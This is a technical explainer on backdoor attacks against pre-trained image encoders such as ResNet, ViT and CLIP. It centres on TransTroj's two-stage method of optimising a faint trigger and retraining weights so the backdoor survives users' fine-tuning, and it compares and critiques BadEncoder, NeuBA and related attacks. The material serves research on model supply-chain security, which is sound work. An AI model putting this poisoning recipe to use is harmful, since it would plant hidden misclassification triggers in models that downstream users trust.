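The other criticism is that a hand-made patch never occurs in the user's data, so nothing in that data reinforces the link between the patch and its embedding, and the model forgets it during fine-tuning. Zhang's team had argued the opposite, choosing rare triggers because they expected fine-tuning to preserve the model's response to inputs absent from its data. Their argument matches the first toy model in the previous section. It fails if the trigger shares features with ordinary inputs, as in the second model.

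Shen's team tested this by training a sentiment classifier on 8,000 Amazon reviews, using words that occur in the reviews at very different rates. The table combines two of their experiments. More insertions mean a weaker backdoor.

| Trigger word | Occurrences in the user's data | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| can | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 |
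| great | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| bad | 931 | 14.8 |

How often a word occurs explains little. "The" is everywhere in the reviews and remained one of the best triggers. The backdoor faded most for "great" and "bad", which matter for telling good reviews from bad ones, probably because training changed how the model processes them. (The result for "the" needs some care. The model produced the attacker's vector only when the word occurred often enough in one text, so ordinary reviews may not have contained the effective trigger at all.)

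This result may not count against TransTroj, whose trigger is supposed to resemble something the user's task is about. Shen's attacker had tied "bad" to an arbitrary vector, and learning what "bad" means in a review probably pulled the word away from that vector. If a trigger resembles a sunflower and its target is the embedding of sunflowers, learning to recognise sunflowers could pull the trigger towards its target. Shen's experiments don't test that case.

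The amount of data had a clearer effect. Shen's team fine-tuned one backdoored model on between 1,000 and 512,000 reviews. Most triggers kept their strength on the smaller sets, weakened from about 128,000 reviews and no longer worked at 512,000. Training for 25 passes over the same data had much less effect, with the triggers weakening at first and then levelling off. The team attributes this to repeated passes adding no new information once the model has converged. They also found that most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples, so few users would remove the backdoor by accident. A fixed vector with an unrelated trigger can survive full fine-tuning of a language model on a dataset of ordinary size, which is more than Wang's criticism would suggest.

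One of Wang's tests on images complicates the criticism. The test kept TransTroj's training but replaced its optimised trigger with others, using "sunflower" as the target class. A patch achieved an attack success rate of 68.84% on CIFAR-100 but only 10.94% on Caltech 101, a set of objects in 101 categories. A pattern of faint stripes, which looks nothing like a sunflower, achieved only 1.43% on CIFAR-100 but 90.61% on Caltech 101. Resemblance is therefore not strictly necessary for a backdoor to survive.

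The low rates are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues give no success rates from before the fine-tuning. The patch may never have been properly linked to the target embedding. Yao's team saw something similar with the latent backdoor. When they replaced the optimised square with random patterns, the success rate on traffic signs stayed below 20%, even though the user had frozen the relevant layers and so could not have erased the backdoor. They concluded that an optimised trigger makes the backdoor easier to plant.

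### Pre-trained Trojan

A later attack made its triggers somewhat resemble the target class, but they still stopped working after fine-tuning. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a backdoor that carries over from image classification to object detection, where a model draws boxes around the objects in a picture. Their trigger is a small image, such as a cartoon character, that a second network repaints in the colours and textures of the target class, for example bananas. They expected these low-level features to remain useful in any visual task.

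The attacker only has to add images to the pre-training data. In the main experiment, these were 1,300 pictures (0.1% of the dataset) of the trigger on a plain white background, all labelled "banana". The white background makes the model associate the label with the trigger alone. In object detection, the attack succeeds if the detector draws a "banana" box around the trigger. The success rate was 88.20% with white backgrounds and 20.35% when the attacker pasted the trigger onto ordinary photographs. Seven older attacks achieved at most 9.37%.

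Taking the trigger's texture from more pictures also raised the attack's success rate. With zebras as the target class, the rate rose from 14.8% with five pictures to 91.4% with 40.

In all these tests, the user froze the pre-trained network and trained only the detector on top. When Liu's team also trained the later stages of the network, keeping the first two frozen, the rate fell from 88.20% to below 20% within six passes over the data. They listed this as a limitation of the attack and wrote in their ethical statement that full fine-tuning can remove the backdoor. They suspect that the backdoor relied on many of the same neurons as clean predictions.

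This attack trained the model to label the trigger "banana", but the training did not require the trigger's embedding to match those of real bananas. In a second version, for an encoder trained without labels, Liu, Zhang and colleagues pulled the trigger's embedding towards those of 40 banana pictures, much as BadEncoder does. With the encoder frozen, this version achieved 37.60% in object detection, against 0.40% for BadEncoder. However, they tested fine-tuning of the network only on the version trained with labels.

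## How TransTroj aligns triggered images with a target class

The attacker's real aim concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, the one a user will build from the published encoder. That model should label ordinary pictures correctly and assign every triggered picture to the target class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *TransTroj*, the preprint of what became *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, write this aim as

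$$\max_{\tilde F}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\mathbb{I}\big(\tilde f(x)=y\big)+\mathbb{I}\big(\tilde f(x\oplus\delta)=t\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the user's dataset, $\tilde F$ the backdoored encoder, $\tilde f$ the user's finished model, $x\oplus\delta$ the picture $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ added, and $t$ the target class. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so with 1,000 pictures the sum can reach 2,000.

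The attacker can't compute this sum without the user's dataset and finished model, so they use shadow images and a few reference images in place of the dataset. They also compare embeddings instead of labels, trying to give a triggered image nearly the same embedding as an image of the target class. This requirement is stricter than the original aim, because a classification head can assign the same label to two very different embeddings, but the attacker can check it using only the encoder.

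### Similarity before and after injection training

Wang and colleagues split the requirement in two, one for the clean encoder $F$ and one for the backdoored encoder $\tilde F$. Let $x^*$ be an ordinary picture of the target class and $d$ a measure of similarity, such as cosine similarity. The triggered picture and $x^*$ are pre-indistinguishable if

$$d\big(F(x\oplus\delta),\,F(x^*)\big)>\epsilon_1$$

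and post-indistinguishable if

$$d\big(\tilde F(x\oplus\delta),\,\tilde F(x^*)\big)>\epsilon_2$$

The attacker does not use the thresholds $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ in training, but raises both similarities as far as possible. "Indistinguishable" is a looser term here than it sounds. With a threshold of 0.8, two embeddings with a similarity of 0.9 would count as indistinguishable, even if a simple test could always tell them apart.

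A trigger can have either property without the other. If an attacker trains an encoder hard enough on an arbitrary sticker, images with the sticker may end up close to the target class in the backdoored encoder, even though they were far from it in the clean one. If the attacker instead optimises a perturbation on the clean encoder, images with that perturbation are close to the target class before the attacker changes any weights.

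Wang and colleagues attribute the backdoor's persistence to pre-indistinguishability, because later training can't alter a similarity measured in the clean encoder. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how similar the embeddings will be in the user's final model. They say post-indistinguishability makes the attack work on any task that includes the target class.

The attack pursues the two properties one after the other:

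| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Goes in | Clean encoder, shadow images, about ten pictures of the target class | Clean encoder, shadow images, the trigger and the reference embedding |
| Stays fixed | All the encoder's weights | The trigger and the reference embedding |
| Changes | The trigger | The encoder's weights |
| Comes out | A trigger | A backdoored encoder |

### Stage one: shaping the trigger

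For an input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, the trigger consists of 150,528 numbers, which the attacker adds to the pixel values:

$$x\oplus\delta=\operatorname{clip}(x+\delta,\,0,\,255),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\xi=10$$

The second expression limits each change to 10. Clipping keeps the result a valid image. If a pixel has the value 250 and the trigger adds 10, clipping reduces the sum from 260 to 255. Very bright and very dark areas therefore lose part of the pattern.

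Wang and colleagues chose a whole-image pattern because, they argue, the discrete pixel values of a patch are awkward to optimise. This isn't very convincing, since Yao's latent backdoor optimised the pixels of a square without apparent difficulty. A better reason may be that a whole-image pattern gives the attacker more values to adjust. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has only 7,500, about 5% as many, although each can change by much more than 10.

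In ordinary training, the pictures stay the same and the weights change. Stage one reverses this. The attacker adds the current pattern to a batch of shadow images, passes them through the clean encoder and measures how similar their embeddings are to the reference embedding $r$. The attacker then follows the gradient of this similarity to adjust the 150,528 numbers, keeps the pattern within the bound and repeats the process with another batch. The loss to minimise is

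$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=-\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}d\big(F(x\oplus\delta),\,r\big)$$

where $D_s$ is the set of shadow images. The minus sign turns a higher similarity into a lower loss.

Suppose the target class is "dog", the reference embedding is $r=(1,0)$, and the clean encoder gives a photograph of a cat the embedding (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0 with $r$. After stage one, the same photograph with the trigger has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a similarity of 0.8. A user later trains a head that computes a dog score minus a cat score, with weights (1, −1). The photograph without the trigger gets 0 − 1 = −1, so the model classifies it as a cat. With the trigger, it gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model classifies it as a dog even though the encoder is still clean.

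This result may not hold for a different user's head. With weights (1, −1.5), for example, the triggered cat would score 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and still be classified as a cat.

The same pattern also has to work on every other picture. If the encoder were linear, adding the trigger would shift every embedding by the same amount, here by (0.8, −0.4). A second cat at (−0.6, 0.8) would move to (0.2, 0.4), where its similarity with $r$ is only 0.45 and the first head still classifies it as a cat. Real encoders are not linear, but the difficulty is similar because the pictures' embeddings start in very different places. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ only measures how well the pattern works on average.

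The bound matters for the same reason. In the linear example, a pattern twice as strong would move the second cat to (1.0, 0), exactly in the direction of $r$. When Wang and colleagues tightened the bound from 10 to 3, the attack became much less successful. They attribute this to triggered embeddings no longer resembling those of the target class.

### Why the reference embedding is an average

For $n$ reference images $x_i^*$, the reference embedding is

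$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x_i^*)$$

A single picture might be a poor example of its class. Suppose the attacker finds four photographs of dogs online, with the embeddings (1.2, −0.2), (1.1, −0.3), (1.3, −0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). The last is perhaps a small dog curled up on a sofa. With the weights (1, −1), it scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the user's model would classify it as a cat. If the attacker used only this photograph as the reference, the attack would move the embeddings of triggered pictures to where the model classifies them as cats. The average of all four embeddings is (1, 0), which scores 1, so the model would classify it as a dog.

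Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used one of their ten dog photographs alone. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 6.43%, and they found that the user's model misclassified that photograph. The attacker can't check for this in advance because the user's model doesn't exist yet, but one misleading photograph has much less influence on an average of ten.

Their general formulation of stage one doesn't use an average embedding. It averages the similarity over every pair of a shadow image and a reference image. With cosine similarity, the two approaches are nearly the same. For a triggered embedding $a$ and reference embeddings $r_1,\dots,r_n$,

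$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(a,r_i)=\frac{a}{\|a\|}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{\|r_i\|}\right)$$

The right-hand side is highest when $a$ points in the direction of the average of the reference embeddings, each scaled to length 1 first. $r$ is the average without this scaling, so longer embeddings count for more. For the four dogs above, the two directions differ by about four degrees. Using $r$ requires one comparison per shadow image instead of ten.

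Averaging embeddings works best for a class whose pictures all look broadly alike. If the embeddings formed two distant clusters, say one for dogs' faces and one for dogs seen from far away, the average could lie between them, where there are few embeddings of real pictures from the class.

### Stage two: retraining the encoder

The attacker now leaves the trigger alone and trains the weights. Training starts from a copy of the clean encoder, and a second copy stays frozen to show where clean pictures belonged originally. The attacker passes each shadow image through the trainable copy both with and without the trigger, and has two goals. Triggered pictures should get embeddings close to $r$, and clean pictures should keep the embeddings they had. With the signs that these goals require, the losses are

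$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}=-\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}d\big(\tilde F(x\oplus\delta),\,r\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}=-\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}d\big(\tilde F(x),\,F(x)\big)$$

and the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. The only difference between a shadow image and its triggered version is the faint pattern, so the encoder can satisfy both terms only by responding strongly to that pattern.

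In the example, the triggered cat moves from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.98, 0.20). Its similarity with $r$ rises to 0.98, and the head with weights (1, −1) now gives it a score of 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78.

| The cat photograph | Embedding | Similarity with $r$ | Dog score minus cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| With the trigger, clean encoder | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
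| With the trigger, backdoored encoder | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The head with weights (1, −1.5) now gives the triggered cat a score of 0.68, so it also classifies it as a dog. This wider margin is useful because the attacker doesn't know which head the user will train.

Stage two also has to move the second cat close to the target, since stage one left it at a similarity of only 0.45. A linear encoder could do this by responding much more strongly to the trigger. If the trigger shifted every embedding by (4.9, 0), the first cat would move to (4.9, 1), which has the same direction as (0.98, 0.20), and the second would move to (4.3, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.98 to the target. The trigger would then affect the embedding's direction far more than the rest of the picture. Real encoders can do this in other ways, without such long embeddings.

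Wang and colleagues conclude that the content of a triggered picture no longer affects the user's model. They base this on heat maps of the image regions that most influence the encoder's output, which for triggered pictures were mostly in the middle. This evidence is weak, since the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle anyway. Their plots of embeddings from a set of pet photographs bear more directly on alignment. The triggered pictures already lie near the target class in the clean encoder, and they merge with it in the backdoored encoder.

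Optimising the trigger before changing the weights probably makes the second stage easier. An arbitrary sticker might leave the cat's embedding at (0, 1), and the weight changes would then have to turn it almost 80 degrees to reach (0.98, 0.20). After stage one, the remaining turn is about 25 degrees. A smaller change to the weights should make it easier to leave clean pictures undisturbed. The drawback is that the attacker optimised the trigger for the clean encoder and doesn't adjust it as the weights change.

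### Why the attack needs both loss terms

If the attacker trained with only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$, the clean encoder would already be optimal, because its similarity with itself is 1. Training would change nothing, and the trigger would have only the effect it gained in stage one.

If the attacker used only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$, the encoder could give every picture the embedding (1, 0), with or without the trigger. This would minimize the loss, but the user's classification head could not distinguish dogs, cats and trucks, and the user would immediately notice the poor accuracy.

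The backdoor could also fail even if the encoder keeps its accuracy. Suppose that training places triggered cats at (0.98, 0.20) as intended but moves real dogs from around (1, 0) to around (0, −1). The user's head would learn to recognise dogs at their new location, and nothing would make it classify the triggered cats as dogs. This can happen because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ compares triggered pictures with $r$, which comes from the clean encoder and stays fixed during stage two. The definition of post-indistinguishability instead compares them with real dogs in the backdoored encoder. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$ keeps those real dogs near their original location.

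The angles between embeddings make this more precise. The angle between two arrows is never larger than the sum of the angles along a detour through other arrows, so

$$\angle\big(\tilde F(x\oplus\delta),\tilde F(x^*)\big)\;\le\;\angle\big(\tilde F(x\oplus\delta),r\big)+\angle\big(r,F(x^*)\big)+\angle\big(F(x^*),\tilde F(x^*)\big)$$

The angle on the left determines post-indistinguishability. On the right, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ reduces the angle between the triggered picture and $r$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$ reduces the angle between the dog's old and new embeddings. Training can't change the remaining angle, between $r$ and the dog's original embedding, which depends on how varied the class is.

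Suppose the triggered cat has a similarity of 0.98 with $r$, a dog originally had a similarity of 0.9 with $r$, and the dog's new embedding has a similarity of 0.99 with its old one. The three angles are about 11, 26 and 8 degrees, which add up to 45. The similarity between the triggered cat and the dog is therefore at least 0.70 in the backdoored encoder, and will usually be higher. For an unusual dog, at 60 degrees from $r$, this lower bound would be much smaller.

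$\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$ directly preserves only the embeddings of the shadow images, which needn't include the reference images. BadEncoder has a separate loss term for its reference images, but TransTroj assumes that an encoder that preserves the embeddings of 50,000 varied photographs will also preserve those of dogs. That assumption is safe when the shadow images come from ImageNet-1K, which contains many breeds of dog, but it would be less safe for a target class that looked like nothing in the shadow set.

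### Missing minus signs and a puzzling λ

Wang and colleagues define $d$ as a similarity and minimise all three losses, so each loss needs a minus sign. They include it in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ but omit it from the stage-two losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$. The first preprint and the later version both have this inconsistency.

As printed, the equations would undo the attack. Minimising the similarity with $r$ would push the triggered cat from (0.8, 0.6) towards (−1, 0), where the head with weights (1, −1) outputs −1, the same as without the trigger. Minimising the similarity between old and new embeddings would also push the embeddings of clean pictures away from their original values. The reported models kept their accuracy and had a working backdoor, so the mistake is almost certainly in the notation, not the experiments. The equations would be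 right if $d$ meant a distance in stage two, but the text doesn't give it a second meaning.

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy begins to fall once $\lambda$ exceeds about 10, the value they use in their main experiments. This result is harder to explain, because $\lambda$ multiplies the term in the paper's formula that protects clean pictures, so a larger value should preserve accuracy better.

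A larger $\lambda$ allows less damage to the embeddings of clean pictures. Suppose that at the start of stage two, triggered pictures have an average similarity of 0.8 with $r$. Clean pictures have a similarity of exactly 1 with their original embeddings, because training hasn't changed anything yet. With $\lambda=10$, the loss is −0.8 − 10 × 1 = −10.8. If training raises the first similarity to 0.98, the loss falls as long as the clean similarity stays above 0.982. With $\lambda=1$, the clean similarity would only have to stay above 0.82.

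One possible explanation is that $\lambda$ multiplied $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ in the experiments, instead of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$. In their settings, Wang and colleagues call $\lambda$ a "ratio" between $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$, which could mean the weight on the backdoor relative to the weight on accuracy. A larger $\lambda$ would then favour the backdoor, which would explain the fall in accuracy. On this reading, the default of 10 gives the backdoor ten times the weight of accuracy, whereas the printed formula gives it a tenth.

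Another possibility is that the formula is right and the training became unstable. A large $\lambda$ multiplies the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$, and with a fixed learning rate the steps could become large enough to overshoot. The paper's wording fits the first explanation slightly better but isn't conclusive. The difference matters because the attack's small loss of accuracy is more impressive if the training gave accuracy only a tenth of the weight.

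### Comparison with universal adversarial perturbations

Stage one is, by itself, an attack on a clean model, and it has a long history. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes an unmodified model err. It is universal if the same change works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that satisfies

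$$\|v\|_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[k(x+v)\ne k(x)\big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $k(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to the picture $x$, and $\alpha$ is the share of pictures that the pattern may fail to fool. They went through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a label, they calculated the smallest addition that would change it, added this to the pattern and scaled the result back to within the bound.

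Their patterns, with the same bound of 10 per pixel that TransTroj uses, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new pictures on six well-known image classifiers. They calculated each pattern from 10,000 pictures. The patterns also partly carried over between models, and the one for the VGG-19 network fooled the five others at least 53% of the time.

Their goal was easier than TransTroj's because any wrong label counted as success. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) also covers the targeted version, in which most pictures with the pattern must receive one chosen label. TransTroj's first stage is targeted too, but its target has to be an embedding because an encoder outputs only a feature vector. Methods that need the model's output labels therefore can't be applied to it directly, as *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out.

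The untargeted results suggest that some classes may be easier targets than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their patterns pushed most pictures towards a few "dominant labels" they hadn't chosen in advance. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. If so, stage one might get closer to $r$ for a dominant class than for one with a small region, leaving less work for stage two.

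How far could an attacker get with stage one alone? Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, attacked unmodified encoders in much the same way, by matching the embedding of a perturbed picture to that of a chosen "threat image". However, they argue that a single shared perturbation often fails because pictures differ so much, which is the problem of the second cat. They instead trained a separate network to produce a new perturbation for every picture, using the loss

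$$\mathcal{L}=2\,\big\|E(x_{\text{adv}})-E(x_{\text{threat}})\big\|_2+\big\|x_{\text{adv}}-x\big\|_2$$

where $E$ is the fixed encoder and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the perturbed picture. The first term moves the embedding towards that of the threat image, and the second keeps the change to the picture small.

They tested this on ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker and the user both had CIFAR-10 pictures, almost every perturbed picture received the threat image's label. When the user's task was a set of animal photographs, an average of 60.8% did, with individual encoders between 21% and 98%. The average rose to 97.7% when the attacker also trained on animal photographs. Even perturbations made for individual pictures depended heavily on how closely the attacker's data resembled the user's. Stage one of TransTroj is harder because it uses a single pattern, but the attacker can make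 up for this by changing the encoder.

An attacker who doesn't change the encoder doesn't have to persuade anyone to download an altered copy. Getting the encoder from its original publisher protects a user against stage two, but not against this attack, because the attacker can compute a perturbation on the same clean encoder. Full fine-tuning doesn't necessarily stop the attack either. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) describes an earlier method by Ban and Dong, pre-trained adversarial perturbation, which computes universal perturbations on a pre-trained model and uses them against models derived from it.

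This makes TransTroj's results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues didn't test their optimised trigger on models fine-tuned from the clean encoder. Those models might also have given some triggered pictures the target label, as happened with the first cat in the example. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the attack's success comes from the altered weights and how much from a weakness the clean encoder already had.

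### Several triggers in one encoder

A single backdoored encoder can serve several target classes. The attacker collects reference images for each class, calculates a separate reference embedding $r_i$ and optimises a separate trigger $\delta_i$ on the clean encoder. In stage two, one round of training ties every trigger to its own class. Wang and colleagues describe this only in words, but the natural extension of their loss is

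$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}(\delta_i,r_i)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$$

Suppose the attacker adds a second target, "truck", with the reference embedding (0, −1). The cat photograph should then get an embedding near (1, 0) with the dog trigger, near (0, −1) with the truck trigger and still near (0, 1) with neither. The loss needs only one $\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}}$ term for clean pictures, however many triggers there are. But if the attacker adds up the other terms, as in this formula, their total weight is five times as large with five triggers as with one, so $\lambda$ may need to rise to protect accuracy as well as before.

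The encoder also has to tell these faint triggers apart, and the 150,528 numbers in an image probably leave plenty of room for that. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five universal perturbations for the same network by changing the order in which they went through the images. The cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, which means they were nearly at right angles to each other.

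Wang and colleagues planted five triggers in one ResNet-18, a small and widely used image model. Each trigger had its own target: "leopard", "yield sign", "sunflower", "dog" or "Samoyed". They then fine-tuned the model separately on five datasets and tested one trigger on each. Every trigger produced its intended label at least 98% of the time.

This test does not show how well the encoder separates triggers for similar classes. Samoyeds are dogs, so the reference embeddings for "dog" and "Samoyed" are probably close together. Wang and colleagues tested the "dog" trigger on a general set of objects and the "Samoyed" trigger on a set of 37 cat and dog breeds. On the breed set, which has no "dog" class, the model might well classify an image with the "dog" trigger as a Samoyed or another breed.

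## What TransTroj's experiments show

### Models, datasets and training

Wang and colleagues tested TransTroj on four image encoders. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other. The fourth is CLIP's image encoder. After planting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the whole of each model for 20 epochs (passes over the data).

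The experiments used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs), Caltech 101 and the larger Caltech 256 (everyday objects), and Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds). In the ResNet-18 tests, the target class was "sunflower" for CIFAR-100 and both Caltech datasets, and "Samoyed" for Oxford-IIIT Pet.

Fine-tuning for 20 epochs is a harder test of a backdoor on larger datasets, because the model processes more images. The pet dataset has 3,680 training images, so the model processes 73,600 in total, counting repeats, compared with one million for each CIFAR dataset. The learning rate was 0.0001 for ResNet-18 and VGG-11 and 0.00001 for the other two models.

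### Attack success after full fine-tuning

These are the attack success rates after 20 epochs on five of the datasets, ordered from least training to most. Wang and colleagues ran two earlier attacks, BadEncoder and NeuBA, for comparison, using the code their inventors had published.

| Encoder | Attack | Pets | Caltech 256 | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TransTroj | 99.73% | 98.79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
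| ResNet-18 | BadEncoder | 81.28% | 26.87% | 5.75% | 1.12% | 9.81% |
| ResNet-18 | NeuBA | 4.47% | 2.92% | 7.71% | 4.62% | 13.74% |
| VGG-11 | TransTroj | 99.07% | 91.47% | 94.03% | 100% | 99.51% |
| VGG-11 | BadEncoder | 75.14% | 33.59% | 5.71% | 3.81% | 9.64% |
| VGG-11 | NeuBA | 60.53% | 48.69% | 53.29% | 49.35% | 57.17% |
| ViT-B/16 | TransTroj | 100% | 99.80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | BadEncoder | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.25% | 0.41% | 0.09% |
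| ViT-B/16 | NeuBA | 64.98% | 56.30% | 67.91% | 78.19% | 81.95% |

TransTroj had the highest rate in every case, by at least 18 points. More training doesn't seem to have weakened it, since it reached 99.5% or more on both CIFAR sets with all three encoders. Its worst result was 91.47%, on Caltech 256 with VGG-11. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the 256 classes lie close together in that encoder's embedding space, so a triggered picture can easily be classified as a neighbouring class. If they are right, these failures didn't happen because fine-tuning erased the backdoor.

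TransTroj's rate also barely fell during fine-tuning. On Caltech 101, where it declined the most, it went from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth. NeuBA's rate on Caltech 256 fell from 97.33% in the second epoch to 46.32% in the twelfth. The NeuBA backdoor worked at first, so its decline shows that the user's training was strong enough to damage another kind of backdoor.

The user would rarely notice a loss of accuracy. In 16 of the 18 combinations of encoder and dataset, the model built on TransTroj's encoder scored less than one point below the model built on a clean encoder, or slightly above it. Both exceptions were on the pet dataset, where accuracy fell from 87.03% to 83.46% with VGG-11 and from 92.75% to 89.26% with ViT-B/16. A user could notice these losses of about 3.5 points only by also training a model from a clean encoder and comparing the two.

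### What BadEncoder's low rates mean

With ResNet-18, BadEncoder's rates of 9.81% on CIFAR-10 and 1.12% on CIFAR-100 are close to the base rates of 10% and 1%, which is what a model with no backdoor would produce. The same is probably true of its rates on traffic signs. The base rate there is harder to guess because the sign classes differ in size. But two very different encoders gave 5.75% and 5.71%, and such close agreement would be unlikely unless the target sign makes up about that share of the test set.

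BadEncoder did better when the user trained less. With VGG-11, its success rate was 75.14% after the 73,600 pictures of the pet task, 58.99% after about 139,000 pictures from Caltech 101 and 33.59% after about 476,000 from Caltech 256. After 784,000 pictures of traffic signs, the backdoor no longer had any effect. This looks like gradual forgetting, which Sha and colleagues also found when they fine-tuned a BadEncoder model. But the datasets also differ in content, and ResNet-18 breaks the pattern with a rate of only 1.04% on Caltech 101.

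The ViT-B/16 results need a different explanation. On CIFAR-10, BadEncoder's success rate was 0.09%, or 9 out of 10,000 pictures with the trigger classified as the target class. But 1,000 of the 10,000 really belong to that class, and a model that had forgotten the trigger would have recognised most of them. Either Wang and colleagues counted differently in this test, or the trigger still had a strong effect and sent the pictures to some other class.

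The second explanation is plausible because TransTroj had a milder version of the same problem. With the misleading dog photograph as its only reference, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.43%, which is also below the base rate. The model must have misclassified at least 357 of the 1,000 real dogs once they carried the trigger, far more than a model with about 95% accuracy would normally get wrong. The trigger therefore worked, but it led the model to choose the wrong class. If the same thing happened to BadEncoder on ViT-B/16, its success rates there don't show whether the backdoor survived.

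### How fair the NeuBA comparison is

The NeuBA results have a more obvious problem. For each attack, Wang and colleagues also give the accuracy of a model fine-tuned from a clean encoder. This baseline shouldn't depend on the attack, and it is the same for BadEncoder and TransTroj. For NeuBA it is usually lower, sometimes by a lot. With ResNet-18, it is 62.56% instead of 82.03% on Caltech 256, and 60.43% instead of 88.09% on the pet dataset.

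So NeuBA must have started from different weights or gone through different training, and the comparison reflects this difference as well as the one between the attacks. In one of these tests, NeuBA's backdoor also lowered accuracy on the pets by a further 11 points to 48.98%, an unusually large drop. Its success rates with ResNet-18 may be low partly because the model was poor to begin with. The problem is smaller on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, where the clean accuracies were 91.93% and 91.52%. TransTroj's success rate there was still 99.51%, while NeuBA's was only 57.17%.

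NeuBA also can't target a chosen class. Wang and colleagues had to extend it from two-class tasks to tasks with up to 256 classes, so its attack success rates depend on how they extended it as well as on how well the backdoor survived.

Jin and colleagues later tested NeuBA independently, again fine-tuning the whole model. They treated it as an untargeted attack and measured how often the model misclassified pictures containing the trigger. On tissue images, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 misclassified 15.66% of pictures with the trigger and 15.61% without it. On aerial photographs, the rates were 12.71% with the trigger and 12.3% without it. NeuBA had practically no effect in either test. This supports the low rates with ResNet-18 in the table, but not the much higher ones with VGG-11 and ViT-B/16.

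BadEncoder's rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the two convolutional networks are therefore the most convincing part of the comparison, because the clean baseline is the same as TransTroj's, the base rate is easy to calculate, and the user trained on a million pictures. BadEncoder's backdoor practically disappeared, while TransTroj kept a rate of at least 99.5%.

### One backdoor on several datasets

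To show that the attacker doesn't need to know the user's dataset, Wang and colleagues chose three classes that occur in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. They tested the backdoor for each class on all three.

| Target class | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |
| Leopard | 100% | 97.24% | 99.04% |
| Kangaroo | 99.99% | 98.21% | 97.39% |

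Accuracy fell by at most 0.76 points. The user's pictures can evidently differ a good deal from the attacker's reference images, since CIFAR-100 consists of tiny images and the Caltech sets of ordinary photographs. But all three datasets contain everyday objects and animals, which these encoders had already learned to represent well. Only the traffic sign task is of a clearly different kind.

Putting five triggers into one encoder made little difference. Three of the five pairs of class and dataset were also tested with a single trigger. With five triggers instead of one, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 99.89% for leopards in CIFAR-100, from 98.68% to 98.21% for sunflowers in Caltech 101, and from 99.73% to 99.51% for Samoyeds in the pets dataset. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of the five datasets.

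### CLIP with a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder

Wang and colleagues tested the backdoor in CLIP under three kinds of use. In the first, the user compared images with sentences without any further training, and the attack success rate was 100% on CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. The attacker had not changed CLIP's text encoder, but CLIP's original training had placed pictures of a class close to sentences that name it. An image that the image encoder embeds like a picture of a sunflower will therefore match "A photo of a sunflower".

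The attack success rate was also 100% on all three datasets when the user froze the encoder and trained a small network on its output for 500 epochs. When the user fine-tuned the whole model instead, the rate was 100%, 98.85% and 99.11%. These are the only tests that compare frozen and fine-tuned encoders for the same attack, and they suggest that fine-tuning lowered the rate by about one point at most.

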